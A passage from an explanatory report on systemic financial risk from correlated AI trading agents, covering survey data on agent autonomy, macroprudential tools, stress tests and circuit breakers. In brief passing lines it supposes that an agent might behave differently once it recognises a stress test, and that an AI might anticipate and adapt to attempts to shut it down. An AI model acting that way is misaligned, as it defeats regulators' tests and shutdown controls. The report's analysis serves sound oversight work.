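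The experiments used reinforcement-learning algorithms that trained together for many rounds, so they provide little evidence about language models trained before they enter a market. Goldstein thinks the results should carry over to real markets because an algorithm, unlike a person in a laboratory, does not know it is in an experiment. But what an algorithm learns depends on the market it learns in, and a real market has many more kinds of traders who might spot the pattern and trade against it.

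### How much agents can do on their own

Few financial firms have given agents this much freedom. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial markets, published a survey on October 26, 2026. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, and 105 completed the full survey, which included detailed questions about agents.

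| Use of AI agents | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support for human decisions | 80% |
| Actions within preset rules | 46% |
| Some autonomy, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Broad autonomy | 2% |

Two percent of the 105 firms is about two firms. At most 9 percent used agents for sensitive tasks such as executing trades or making payments, or planned to within a year. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese report on a Financial Times story, reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI make trading decisions on its own.

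Given these figures, a crash caused by fully autonomous language-model agents is unlikely in the near term, at least among the firms surveyed, but correlated trading is still possible. If 50 fund managers ask the same model about the same news and each approves its advice to sell, the funds sell together even though a person has checked every trade. The survey also leaves out households, as well as firms that British regulators do not supervise.

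The three largest suppliers accounted for 79 percent of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. The Bank of England's 2024 survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, found that the top three made up 73 percent of reported cloud providers, but only 44 percent of model providers and 33 percent of data providers. The regulators caution against comparing the surveys directly because the firms and questions changed.

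Concentration in computing is an imperfect sign of how alike agents' decisions are. An outage could stop two banks that run different models on the same cloud, but the banks would not necessarily make the same trades. The figures for model providers are more relevant, though they do not show how many firms give the same model the same task. Firms may not know how similar their systems are to their competitors'. Outside suppliers provided 53 percent of the AI systems that firms considered most important, up from 35 percent in 2024, and 凤凰网 reports that only 24 percent of firms said they understood such systems in depth.

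Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that in November the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee considered the risk of correlated decisions, examining how markets might react when many agents respond to similar information.

Central banks are also building an experiment to study how alike AI agents act. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), a partnership with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank, will have language-model agents manage portfolios in a simulated market and compare their choices with those of managers that follow fixed rules. The central banks want to find out how the agents interpret information, allocate money and respond to constraints, and which conditions make their decisions more or less correlated. In June 2026, BIS listed the project as ongoing, with no results.

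## Macroprudential policy, or regulating the system as a whole

Central banks dealt with firms that act alike long before they studied AI agents. Most financial rules are microprudential, meaning they judge institutions one at a time and aim to keep each one sound. A supervisor who checks one bank's capital has much the same view as a reviewer who checks one agent's request. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments added macroprudential policy, which aims to keep the whole financial system sound.

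### Sound banks and an unsound system

The argument for such rules predates the crisis. Crockett (2000) disputes the maxim that "financial stability is ensured as long as each and every institution is sound" in *Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability*, a speech he gave as head of the BIS. He argues that the soundness of every institution is unnecessary, because the system can survive the occasional failure of a bank, and also insufficient, because what one bank does to stay sound can damage the others.

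Crockett compares the financial system to a portfolio in which each bank is one security. A microprudential supervisor watches each security separately, while a macroprudential one cares about the whole portfolio and therefore about correlation. Suppose ten banks each have a 1 percent chance of failing this year. If their risks are independent, there is almost a 10 percent chance that at least one will fail, but practically no chance that all ten will. If they all hold the same loans and can only fail together, the chance of a failure drops to 1 percent, but any failure brings down the whole system. A supervisor who examines one bank finds the same 1 percent in both cases.

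In 2003, Claudio Borio, an economist at the BIS, compared microprudential and macroprudential regulation. The first treats risk as coming from outside a bank, whereas the second assumes that banks create some of it by reacting to one another. Borio's later work separates how risk builds up over time from how it is spread across firms at any one moment. *The Fundamental Principles of Financial Regulation* (2009), by Brunnermeier, Crockett and three other economists, distinguishes firms that are systemic individually from firms that are systemic as part of a herd. The 100 funds in the fire-sale example are systemic only as a herd, since each is small but they all react in the same way.

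The two approaches often lead to the same advice, but they conflict in a recession. Suppose ten banks each have loans of 100 and capital of 8, and must hold capital of at least 8 percent of their loans. A recession then costs each bank 1, leaving it with capital of 7 and loans of 99. If investors won't provide new capital, the microprudential advice is to shrink the loans to 87.5, because 7 is 8 percent of 87.5. That is right for any one bank, but if all ten do it, borrowers lose almost 12 percent of their credit, more of them default, and the banks lose money again. Yet as Crockett observes, a supervisor would hardly tell one bank to keep lending freely for the sake of the system.

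### What each tool does

Regulators can prepare for this conflict with a countercyclical capital buffer, which is extra capital that banks must hold while lending is booming and can use in a downturn. The buffer normally ranges from 0 to 2.5 percent of a bank's risk-weighted assets. With a buffer of 2 percent, each of the ten banks would enter the recession with capital of 10. After losing 1, it would still have 9, or just over 9 percent of its loans. If the regulator then removes the buffer, the requirement goes back to 8 percent and no bank has to cut its lending. Otherwise, each bank has to shrink its loans to 90.

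Surcharges require a bank to hold more capital if its failure would do more damage to others. For the largest global banks, they range from 1 to 3.5 percent of risk-weighted assets. A bank with $1 trillion of such assets and a 2 percent surcharge needs an extra $20 billion of capital. Surcharges make a very large bank less likely to fail, but they don't address the risk from many small firms acting alike.

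Liquidity requirements give a bank time during a run. Under the main international standard, a bank must hold enough cash and easily sold assets to cover 30 days of heavy withdrawals, so that it doesn't have to sell loans at a loss. The standard assumes that companies outside finance will withdraw at most 40 percent of their uninsured deposits in that time, but the run on Silicon Valley Bank was much faster.

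Margin floors weaken the margin spiral by limiting how much traders can borrow in calm times. Many funds borrow through repo, a short-term loan secured on bonds, where the margin is called a "haircut". With a haircut of 2 percent, the lender provides £98 for every £100 of bonds, so a fund with £1 million of its own money can hold £50 million of them. If lenders double the haircut in a crisis, the fund can hold only £25 million and must sell the rest. A permanent floor of 4 percent would have limited the fund to £25 million from the start. However, funds would then buy fewer bonds in normal times, so governments and companies may pay more to borrow.

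Deposit insurance removes the reason to join a bank run for anyone whose balance is below the limit. In Crockett's view, it also allows supervisors to let a bad bank fail, because the depositors are safe. But insured depositors have little reason to care how much risk their bank takes.

When a central bank acts as lender of last resort, it lends to sound firms against good collateral so that they don't have to sell assets at fire-sale prices. In the gilt crisis of 2022, the Bank of England went further than lending and bought £19.3 billion of gilts. Firms that expect such a rescue may prepare less carefully for the next crisis.

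### Measuring one firm's contribution

To decide who should face stricter rules, regulators need an estimate of how much each firm adds to the danger. The economists Tobias Adrian and Markus Brunnermeier proposed a measure called CoVaR. It builds on value at risk, or VaR, which is the loss that a firm exceeds only rarely, say in 1 percent of weeks. CoVaR is the VaR of the whole system, calculated for weeks when one particular firm is in a given condition. The contribution of firm i is then

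ΔCoVaRᵢ = CoVaR(system, when firm i's loss equals its VaR) − CoVaR(system, when firm i has a median week)

For example, suppose the figures for two banks are as follows.

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's own VaR | 10% | 15% |
| System's VaR when the bank has a median week | 4% | 4% |
| System's VaR when the bank's loss equals its VaR | 9% | 5% |
| ΔCoVaR | 5 points | 1 point |

Bank B is riskier on its own, so a microprudential supervisor would worry about it more, but Bank A adds more risk to the system. Among American financial firms, Adrian and Brunnermeier found only a weak link between a firm's own risk and the risk it adds to the system.

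The measure also works for groups of firms that behave alike. If a large bank splits into 100 identical small ones, each has the same ΔCoVaR in percentage terms as the original, because they all have their terrible weeks at the same time. But a high ΔCoVaR doesn't prove that a firm causes the others' losses, since the same bad news may have hit them all. The estimates also depend on rare events. Twenty years of weekly data contain only about ten weeks in the worst 1 percent, and nobody could calculate a useful figure for a trading agent that started last month.

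### Asking the firms and adding up the answers

Published statistics contain little information about how firms would react to one another. BIS's *Making macroprudential concerns operational* (2004) points out that the usual indicators are firm-level data "grossed up" to the size of the system. The Bank of England (2024) asked the firms directly. In its system-wide exploratory scenario, about 50 banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds and other firms worked through the same imaginary two-week crisis, in which gilt yields rise by 1.15 percentage points and a medium-sized hedge fund defaults.

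In the first round, the funds, insurers and pension schemes reported day by day how they would respond, and banks reported how much they would lend and buy. The Bank added up the answers, scaled them to the size of the whole market, and compared what the firms expected of one another. It then made the scenario worse to reflect their combined responses and asked the firms again what they would do.

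The total mattered most in the sterling corporate bond market, where about £1 billion is traded on a typical day. Pension schemes, insurers, investment funds and banks planned to sell about £7.5 billion between them. Banks acting as dealers were willing to buy about £4 billion, and just five of them accounted for 85 percent of that. About £3 billion of the sell orders went unfilled. In the second round, after prices fell further, about £2 billion still went unfilled. Most sellers needed cash or wanted to reduce their risk almost regardless of price, while many potential buyers would have taken weeks or months to step in.

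The comparison also exposed plans that couldn't all work. More than half of the fund managers considered extra repo borrowing an option in an emergency. Over a third of those managers had at least one fund to which no bank in the exercise would have lent more. The banks feared further defaults, so refusing was prudent for each of them, even though they drew £20 billion from the central bank. The Bank of England has since opened a facility that can lend directly to some pension schemes, insurers and LDI funds.

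Some of the bond sales resulted from a safeguard introduced after the gilt crisis, when regulators told LDI funds to hold enough collateral to survive a rise in yields of about 2.5 percentage points. In the scenario, the funds met their margin calls from these buffers instead of selling gilts. To refill the buffers within days, they asked pension schemes for £16.5 billion, and the schemes raised most of it by selling assets, including corporate bonds. The safeguard thus protected the gilt market but moved some of the selling to other markets. BNN Bloomberg's *Non banks are underprepared for times of crisis, BOE warns* (2024) reports that Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said the exercise was valuable because it showed how stress can cascade from one market to another.

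The exercise did not confirm every part of fire-sale theory. The Bank found no evidence that lower corporate bond prices would force significant further sales, as they do in the 100-fund example. There were also enough buyers for gilts, but banks were willing to hold only another £0.5 billion of long-dated gilts without charging more.

These results depend on the firms' positions on October 31, 2023. At that time, hedge funds lent more in the gilt repo market than they borrowed, but a year later they were net borrowers of about £50 billion. The Bank estimated that if banks cut their repo lending to hedge funds by 10 percent in a similar crisis, the funds might sell up to £5 billion more in gilts, which would use up the remaining buyers' capacity. The firms' answers also describe what they think they would do, and frightened managers might act differently.

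### Evidence and known failures

Some of the best evidence on capital buffers comes from Spain, which in 2000 began requiring banks to set aside extra money in good years. Gabriel Jiménez and colleagues (2017) compared companies whose banks had larger and smaller buffers. In the crisis that began in 2008, an extra percentage point of buffer raised lending to a company by about 9 percentage points and its employment by about 6. But the buffers did much less to restrain the boom, and Spain still suffered a severe banking crisis.

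A broader comparison by Eugenio Cerutti, Stijn Claessens and Luc Laeven covers 119 countries from 2000 to 2013. Credit, especially to households, grew more slowly where governments used macroprudential tools. The tools worked less well in busts and in countries with large, open financial systems. Such comparisons may understate the effect, because governments tend to tighten the rules when credit is growing fast.

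The UK exercise offers some evidence on the newer rules for LDI funds. In the exercise, non-banks sold about £4.7 billion of gilts in total, compared with the £38 billion that LDI and pension funds sold in the first three weeks of the 2022 crisis. The hypothetical rise in yields was only slightly smaller than the real one. But LDI funds had also cut their leverage since 2022, so the buffers can't fully explain the smaller sales.

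In *Marrying the micro- and macroprudential dimensions of financial stability*, Knight (2006), Crockett's successor at the BIS, found that the approach was gaining ground but still faced analytical, institutional and political hurdles. The analytical hurdle is that regulators tend to act too late because, as Crockett had warned, risk looks lowest near the peak of a boom, when asset prices are high and few borrowers default. In 2019, Germany announced its first countercyclical buffer, of 0.25 percent, and gave banks until July 2020 to build it up. The regulator cancelled the buffer after the pandemic began, before banks had to comply.

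Activity can also move to firms that the rules don't cover. Shekhar Aiyar, Charles Calomiris and Tomasz Wieladek (2014) studied British banks whose regulator had raised their capital requirements. These banks lent less, but local branches of foreign banks, which were not subject to the requirements, offset about a third of the drop by lending more. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, compare risk to a balloon that expands in one place when squeezed in another.

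Danielsson and Uthemann also warn of lobbying, since it is hard to justify spending large sums to prevent a crisis that may be decades away. In 2018, after years of pressure from mid-sized banks, the US Congress raised the threshold for the strictest rules from $50 billion of assets to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had asked for a higher threshold, had about $200 billion in assets when it failed, and the 30-day liquidity standard did not apply to it.

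### How far the tools fit AI agents

Within finance, most of these tools would work the same way if AI agents made the decisions. A capital buffer absorbs a loss no matter who caused it, and a margin floor limits an AI trader's borrowing as strictly as a person's. This counts against Reed and colleagues' claim that macroprudential tools "focus on human failure" and not on failures that emerge when agents interact. The managers of the LDI funds never agreed to sell together, which also contradicts their claim that correlated behaviour by humans is always intentional.

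Their claim is stronger for tools that depend on human reaction time. A central bank might need a night or a weekend to arrange an emergency loan, but a run by AI agents could be over in minutes. A committee that meets a few times a year could still set buffers in advance, but it could not decide during such a run when to release them.

In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a report for the European Systemic Risk Board's scientific advisers, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) compare eleven current features of AI with five sources of systemic risk. The difficulty of monitoring AI systems adds to all five. Concentration among AI providers and the use of similar models each add to four. Cecchetti and colleagues still think the existing tools will probably be enough if regulators recalibrate them, for instance by adjusting liquidity requirements for faster runs.

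But the economists also write that concentration and similar models, two of the three features they consider most important, may require fundamental changes beyond the current framework. European financial authorities also have no macroprudential power over the AI providers, most of which are based outside the EU. The comparison rests on the economists' judgement, and they do not estimate how much larger any buffer should be.

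Stress tests may be easier to adapt. In *Engaging with the machine*, Breeden (2024) suggests using them to find out how AI trading models would interact, although in October 2024 she saw no need yet for macroprudential measures on AI. Reed and colleagues report that a UK parliamentary committee has since called for AI-specific stress tests by the end of 2026. The Bank of England's exercise took 17 months from launch to final report, partly because people at each firm had to work out their answers. A regulator with access to the agents could run many more rounds and record what the agents do instead of what their owners predict. But firms would have to share systems they now keep secret, and an agent that recognized the test might behave differently.

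Regulators could also use AI to watch the financial system. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that AI suits microprudential work much better than macroprudential work, and they propose six criteria for judging how well it suits a task. The table shows their ratings for the two extremes.

| Criterion | Fraud, compliance and consumer protection | Global systemic crises |
|---|---|---|
| Data to learn from | Ample | Very rare or none |
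| How far the rules can change | Very little | Completely |
| Objectives | Clear | Complex and conflicting |
| Who has authority | One decision-maker | Many, in several countries |
| Responsibility for mistakes | Mostly clear | Unclear even afterwards |
| Cost of mistakes | Small | Very severe |

A typical developed country has a systemic crisis in only one year out of 43, and each crisis differs in its details. Banks also respond to new rules by changing their behaviour, so a pattern in old data may disappear once a regulator relies on it. The paper's 2024 version describes AI as matching patterns without understanding them, and that description is out of date. But an AI that reasons better still has few crises to learn from, and it cannot settle a political question such as whether taxpayers should rescue a bank.

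The AI reviewers that approve agents' actions do work of the first kind. They have many examples to learn from and fairly clear rules, and for most actions a mistake does little harm. An AI that decided when to slow down every agent at once would face many of the problems in the right-hand column. If it ran on the same model as the agents, it might also miss the same problems they do, which is why Danielsson and Uthemann want regulators to use different AI systems from the firms they supervise.

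Outside finance, a regulator would lack much of what makes these tools work. A bank needs a licence and must report what it owns and owes, but anyone can start 1,000 agents without telling a regulator. An agent that pushes code to GitHub has no balance sheet, so a capital requirement could not apply to it. The nearest equivalent of a capital buffer is spare server capacity, which GitHub, not the agents' owners, has to pay for.

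## What circuit breakers do and fail to do

A circuit breaker halts or slows activity when a system-wide measure, such as a share index, crosses a set threshold. It acts during a crisis, whereas capital buffers and margin floors have to be in place before one starts. Circuit breakers avoid the weakness of separate approvals because an index reflects the combined effect of all traders' actions. But a halt blocks sensible orders along with harmful ones, and traders who expect a halt may rush to trade before it begins.

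### Four kinds of breaker

American markets use the first three kinds in the table, and American money market funds had the fourth until 2023.

| Kind | What sets it off | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide halt | The S&P 500 falls 7, 13 or 20 percent below the previous day's close | All share trading, for 15 minutes at 7 or 13 percent and for the rest of the day at 20 percent |
| Single-stock price band | Offers stay at the edge of a share's permitted price range for 15 seconds | Trading in that share, for at least five minutes |
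| Order-book pause | Waiting orders would move the price too far if they all went through | Trading in one futures contract, for a few seconds |
| Redemption gate | A fund runs short of assets it can quickly turn into cash | Withdrawals from that fund, for up to ten business days |

Exchanges adopted market-wide halts in 1988, after a crash in which the Dow Jones Industrial Average lost more than 20 percent in a day. A market fall of 7 or 13 percent stops trading for 15 minutes, but each of these halts can occur only once a day, the SEC notes. After a halt at 7 percent, trading does not stop again until the market is down 13 percent. From 3:25 p.m. on, only a fall of 20 percent stops trading, according to *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a guide for investors.

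Price bands followed the flash crash of 2010. The band usually extends 5 percent above and below the average price of the last five minutes for shares in large companies, and 10 percent for most other shares. According to Moise and Flaherty (2017), in *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, no exchange may carry out a trade outside the band. If sellers are offering shares at the bottom of the band and nobody takes or cancels those offers within 15 seconds, the share's main exchange declares a five-minute pause. It then reopens trading with an auction, which collects orders and matches them at a single price.

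A price band resembles per-action approval because it permits or refuses one trade at a time, but the band moves with the prices everyone else has recently paid. The system of bands, called the LULD Plan, is still growing. The SEC approved bands for overnight trading in 2026, and the plan's exchanges expect that trading to begin on December 6.

### What a pause can achieve

A trading halt helps if more buyers are present when trading resumes. In the 100-fund example, the bad news and the first round of forced sales each lower the bond's price by 1 percent, and every fund then has to sell another 8.1. If the exchange halts trading at that point, the funds are still over their leverage limit and will sell as soon as they can. But if enough new buyers arrive during the halt to halve the price impact, the later rounds of sales shrink quickly, and the total fall is 2.7 percent instead of 5 percent.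 If no new buyers arrive, the halt only postpones the fall, and if lenders raise margins during the halt, the fall gets worse.

A longer pause also gives people time to find a typing error or read the news, and a halt can interrupt a rush to sell. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, compare a spiral of share sales with a bank run and call circuit breakers the standard tool for containing it. In Diamond and Dybvig's model of a bank run, suspending withdrawals protects sound loans. A halt in share trading offers similar protection only if the shares are worth more than frightened sellers are accepting. If the price is falling because of true bad news, the halt keeps people from trading at the right price.

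The best-known success of a circuit breaker is a five-second trading pause on May 6, 2010. At 2:45:28 p.m., CME's system paused E-mini trading after calculating that orders waiting in the book could set off a further chain of price falls. According to the joint staff report, selling pressure eased during the pause and more buyers appeared. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise.

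The evidence that the pause helped prices recover is its timing, but the recovery also began just after the reporting system started labelling delayed trades as late. The pause also failed to protect individual shares, since Accenture fell to one cent a few minutes later.

Price bands have fired far more often, so researchers have more data on them. Moise and Flaherty found that prices tended to return to their earlier range after a pause, which suggests that many pauses began with a brief shortage of buyers or sellers, though the prices might have returned without a pause. They also found that cancelled trades, their rough measure of obvious errors, were no rarer under the bands than under the simpler single-share breakers the bands replaced. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019) cites another staff study that compared the two systems and found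 some evidence, depending on the method, that the bands reduced extreme, short-lived price swings.

### The magnet effect

Suppose a fund has to raise $10 million by the end of the day and plans to sell shares gradually over five hours. If the index is already down 6 percent, a trading halt could keep the fund from selling in time, so its manager sells everything at once. If many managers do this, their sales trigger the halt they feared. Economists call this the magnet effect. *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) shows in a model how traders who bring their trades forward can make prices swing more than they would without a breaker.

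In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) model a market in which the effect occurs even though nobody panics.

1. Two groups of investors disagree about what a share is worth. The optimists borrow money to buy more shares.
2. While the market is open, the optimists can sell whenever bad news arrives, so their debts are manageable. The price is an average of the two groups' valuations, weighted by their wealth.
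3. When the market closes, nobody can sell. Bad news during the closure could ruin an optimist who owes money, so the optimists refuse to go into it with any debt.
4. The pessimists have to take the shares that the optimists give up, and will do so only at their own lower valuation. At the threshold, the price therefore depends on the pessimists alone, however little money they have.
5. The optimists can see this coming, so they start selling as the price approaches the threshold. Their sales push the price down, make it swing more and bring the halt closer.

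Say the optimists value a share at $100 and the pessimists at $90. If the optimists hold nine tenths of the wealth, the price is about $99 while the market is open, and it has to fall by 9 percent before a closure even if neither group changes its mind about the company. If the two groups are equally rich, the price starts at about $95 and has to fall by 5 percent. This is why the breaker does more damage in the model when pessimists have less money.

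In the working-paper version, Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) also found that a tight breaker helps by making very large price ranges within a day rarer, although it makes medium-sized ones more common. They warn that regulators who count how often an index fell by 5 percent before it had a breaker will underestimate how often a 5 percent breaker will fire.

Halts are so rare that the economists tested the model mostly on days without one. Vereckey explains in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that they measured how far the market was from the nearest threshold at each moment and compared this distance with E-mini trading between 2013 and 2020. As the market approached the threshold, price swings grew at an increasing rate, sharp falls became more likely and trading volume rose. This pattern fits the model, but it is weaker evidence than it first appears, because a market near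 its breaker has already fallen a long way, and large falls make prices swing even in markets without a breaker.

By contrast, *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) reports that trading calmed down as individual shares approached their daily price limits. Both results may be right, because a share at its limit can still trade at that price and its owner can sell other shares to raise cash, whereas a market-wide halt blocks every sale. A survey by the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy concludes that in most theoretical models any stoppage does worse than uninterrupted trading, but that price limits can sometimes benefit society.

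### China's four-day breaker

In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker based on the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies. A fall of 5 percent stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 7 percent closed the market for the day. On January 4, the first day of trading under the rule, the index reached both thresholds, the second seven minutes after trading resumed. On January 7, it reached both within half an hour of the opening. Regulators suspended the breaker the same day.

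The second threshold was only 2 percentage points below the first. When trading resumed, anyone who wanted to sell that day knew that a small further fall would end the session. Something similar had happened in the United States on October 27, 1997, when a 350-point fall in the Dow, about 4.5 percent, halted trading for half an hour. Twenty-four minutes after trading resumed, the Dow reached a second threshold that closed the market. Prices stabilized the next day. American regulators then replaced the point thresholds with wider ones set as percentages.

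Bad news about the Chinese economy was also driving prices down, and it continued to do so without the breaker. The Shanghai Composite index fell by more than 5 percent on January 11 and more than 6 percent on January 26. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, by Wang, Kim and colleagues, examines how price movements passed between A shares and B shares, two classes of share in Chinese companies. It concludes that the halts failed to stabilize the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to news. This is stronger evidence than the speed of the second halt, but it still rests on two days of halts.

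### The American halts of March 2020

The American breaker had fired only once before 2020. It then fired four times in ten days, on March 9, 12, 16 and 18, as the pandemic spread. Each time, the S&P 500 fell by 7 percent and trading stopped for 15 minutes. The index never reached the 13 percent threshold, but on the first three days it closed below its level at the halt, down 7.6, 9.5 and 12.0 percent for the day. On March 18, it recovered slightly to close down 5.2 percent.

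Exchanges regard the halts as a success. Nandini Sukumar, head of their trade association, the World Federation of Exchanges, said its research shows that the halts helped relieve pressure on the market, according to Markets Media. A working group of exchanges and trading firms also concluded that the halts had calmed trading without doing harm. The SEC made the rules permanent in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022).

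Hui Chen, one of the economists behind the 2024 model, told Vereckey that the data showed "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the index approached the threshold, and that the market would probably have been fine without the halts. The two views may both be right, since a halt can be harmless and unnecessary. Neither side can observe how the same mornings would have gone without a breaker. The Federal Reserve also cut interest rates to almost zero and began buying bonds during those ten days, so calmer trading after a halt may have had another cause.

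### Gates on money market funds

Money market funds offer a better comparison, because many of them faced the same shock on the same days at different distances from a threshold. These funds buy short-term debt and normally let investors withdraw at any time. Under American rules adopted in 2014, a fund that invested in company debt could suspend withdrawals for up to ten business days, or charge a fee of up to 2 percent on them, if it could turn less than 30 percent of its assets into cash within a week.

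A fund that looks safe can still be close to the threshold. Suppose a fund has $10 billion, of which $3.5 billion is liquid, and pays withdrawals from the liquid part. Withdrawals of about $714 million, or 7 percent of the fund, would reduce its liquid share to 30 percent. Funds had to publish this share every day, so an investor with a payroll to meet could watch it fall and take money out before a gate blocked withdrawals. Marco Cipriani and colleagues had warned in 2014 that gates could cause this kind of pre-emptive run.

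In March 2020, institutional funds of this kind lost about 30 percent of their assets in two weeks, but none closed its gate. Lei Li and three other economists (2021) compared the funds day by day and found that investors withdrew money faster from funds closer to the threshold. News about the pandemic can't explain a difference between funds on the same day. But funds with few liquid assets might have lost more investors even without gates, because they were more likely to have to sell debt at a loss. The study is good evidence that investors watched liquidity, but only suggestive evidence that they did so because of the gate. The SEC abolished the gates in 2023.

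### August 24, 2015

On the morning of August 24, 2015, American share prices plunged at the opening after a sell-off in China, but the market-wide circuit breaker did not trigger because its data were out of date. According to an SEC staff note reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, S&P 500 shares were down as much as 8 percent at current prices, enough for a halt. But the published index used only prices from each share's main exchange. By 9:35 a.m., the New York Stock Exchange had opened just 38 percent of the S&P 500 companies listed there, and the index was still calculated using Friday's closing prices for the others. It showed a fall of only 5.2 percent, so trading continued.

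The price bands, by contrast, triggered 1,278 halts, including 1,058 in 327 exchange-traded products, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016). Most of these products are exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold many companies' shares and trade like a single share. Normally, arbitrageurs keep an ETF's price close to the value of its holdings. That morning they could not be sure what the holdings were worth, because many of the shares had not started trading. One adviser's clients had stop-loss orders set to sell after a 15 percent fall, but the sales went through at a 30 percent loss.

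The bands also made it easier for prices to fall than to recover, because they were twice their normal width until 9:45. An ETF worth $100 could drop to $72.90 in three steps of 10 percent, but after 9:45 it needed seven steps of 5 percent to get back. If the price hit the top of its band at each of the first six steps, the pauses alone would take half an hour. Reopening auctions added to the delay. The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* quotes the SEC's finding that one exchange, NYSE Arca, limited the price at which its auctions could reopen an ETF, which left many orders unfilled.

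In what it called an exploratory analysis, a consulting firm compared three ETFs that track the S&P 500 to find out whether the halts did harm (SEC, *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015*, 2017). Two of the ETFs had no halts, and the gap between their buying and selling prices was about six times its usual size. The third had two halts, and between them its gap exceeded 250 times the usual size. News about the companies can't explain the difference, since all three ETFs hold the same shares. But a halt occurs only when an ETF is already in trouble, and that trouble could also have widened the gap.

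In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, Gerig and Murphy (2016) examined which ETFs had trading halts that day. ETFs whose prices normally followed the S&P 500 most closely were 21 times as likely to be halted as those that followed it least. Investors who want to leave the whole market quickly tend to sell these ETFs, so the halts were concentrated where investors' behaviour was probably most correlated.

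Regulators have since changed how trading restarts. Previously, other exchanges could resume trading a share after ten minutes even if its main exchange had not reopened it. The Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* (2017) requires them to wait for the main exchange's auction unless that exchange has a technical fault. The main exchanges now widen the permitted price range each time they extend an auction. In 2019, the SEC also approved ending the double-width bands at the opening.

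### What to measure and what to announce

Most breakers measure price, which is easy to observe, but a 7 percent fall could come from either bad news or a shortage of buyers. Chen recommends looking for more direct signs of disorder. An exchange could, for example, measure how many orders remain in the book. In May 2010, the E-mini book had almost no buy orders left, whereas a market that is absorbing bad news normally may still have plenty of buyers at the lower price. This measure can also mislead, because traders can cancel orders in an instant and spoofers can place fake ones.

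A breaker could also be triggered by volatility instead of the price level. In the model in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, this reduces the magnet effect. A slow fall of 7 percent might not cause a halt at all, so traders have less reason to sell ahead of one than they do with a price threshold, when they know exactly how much further the market can fall before a halt.

An exchange could also keep its threshold secret, so that traders would not know when to rush to trade before a halt. But they might then start worrying earlier, and a firm that needs to raise cash could not plan around a halt. Chen also recommends setting a wider threshold in markets where prices normally move more, because a 5 percent breaker will interfere with ordinary trading far more often in China than in the United States.

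### Markets that halt separately

When one market halts, people who still want to sell go to another. In Subrahmanyam's model, a large market and a smaller one both have breakers, and traders who fear a halt in the large market switch to the smaller one. Prices then swing less in the large market and more in the smaller one, so the breaker would look like a success to anyone who measured only the large market. The American market-wide halt, which NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) describes as coordinated across markets, avoids much of this problem.

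When the pound crashed on October 7, 2016, no common circuit breaker covered the whole market. CME paused trading in sterling futures as the price fell, but the pause didn't apply to trading directly between banks and other dealers, where most trading in the pound takes place. Some dealers' programs used the futures price as a guide, and the BIS report on the crash suggests that some dealers stopped offering prices when it disappeared, which left even fewer buyers. The pause may have protected futures traders while making the fall in the pound worse. The report bases this on the order of events, and dealers were already withdrawing for other reasons, so it can't show how much of the fall the pause caused.

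Halting all markets together also has drawbacks. It leaves people with nowhere to sell, and in Chen and colleagues' model the inability to sell creates the magnet effect. It can also make unrelated shares move together. If bad news about a few large banks takes the index close to its threshold, someone who owns shares in a financially healthy food company has a reason to sell them too.

### Danielsson's objection

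In *AI and financial stability* (2025), Danielsson doubts that circuit breakers can be extended to AI. Traditional breakers suspend trading, but he argues that AI systems "cannot simply be turned off". Firms come to depend on them, so a shutdown might cause more disruption than it prevents. Systems at different institutions also interact, and an AI might anticipate an attempt to shut it down and adapt.

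The point about dependence is strong if a regulator wants to switch off the AI systems, because a bank that uses AI to detect fraud, answer customers and manage its cash would lose all three. But a breaker can stop trading without doing that. CME's five-second pause did not switch off any firm's program, and an exchange can likewise refuse orders from AI traders while the banks' other systems keep running. Even then, a bank that can't trade may be unable to hedge its losses or raise cash, so a long halt is still expensive.

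AI traders might also anticipate a halt, producing the magnet effect faster. They could continuously calculate the distance to every threshold and sell in milliseconds, which makes a fixed, public price threshold riskier. A halt that depended on volatility or the number of remaining buyers would be harder to anticipate. Traders can't get around a halt if the exchange controls the only place to trade, but they can leave before it starts or, if another market is still open, trade there.

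Danielsson instead proposes that central banks commit in advance to step in automatically when prices fall by a set amount. If a central bank promises to buy a certain bond once its price has fallen by 5 percent, a fund that fears a 10 percent fall has less reason to rush to sell. A known threshold for a trading halt has the opposite effect, because it gives traders a reason to sell before the halt. The promise depends on the central bank's willingness to buy, and it might encourage funds to borrow more. Danielsson acknowledges that traders could exploit a badly designed scheme, for instance by pushing the price down to the level that forces the central bank to buy.

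## Controls for a population of AI agents

Five kinds of control can act on the combined effect of many agents: aggregate limits, staggered or varied triggers, prices on scarce capacity, halts, and backstops such as the promise to buy bonds that Danielsson describes.

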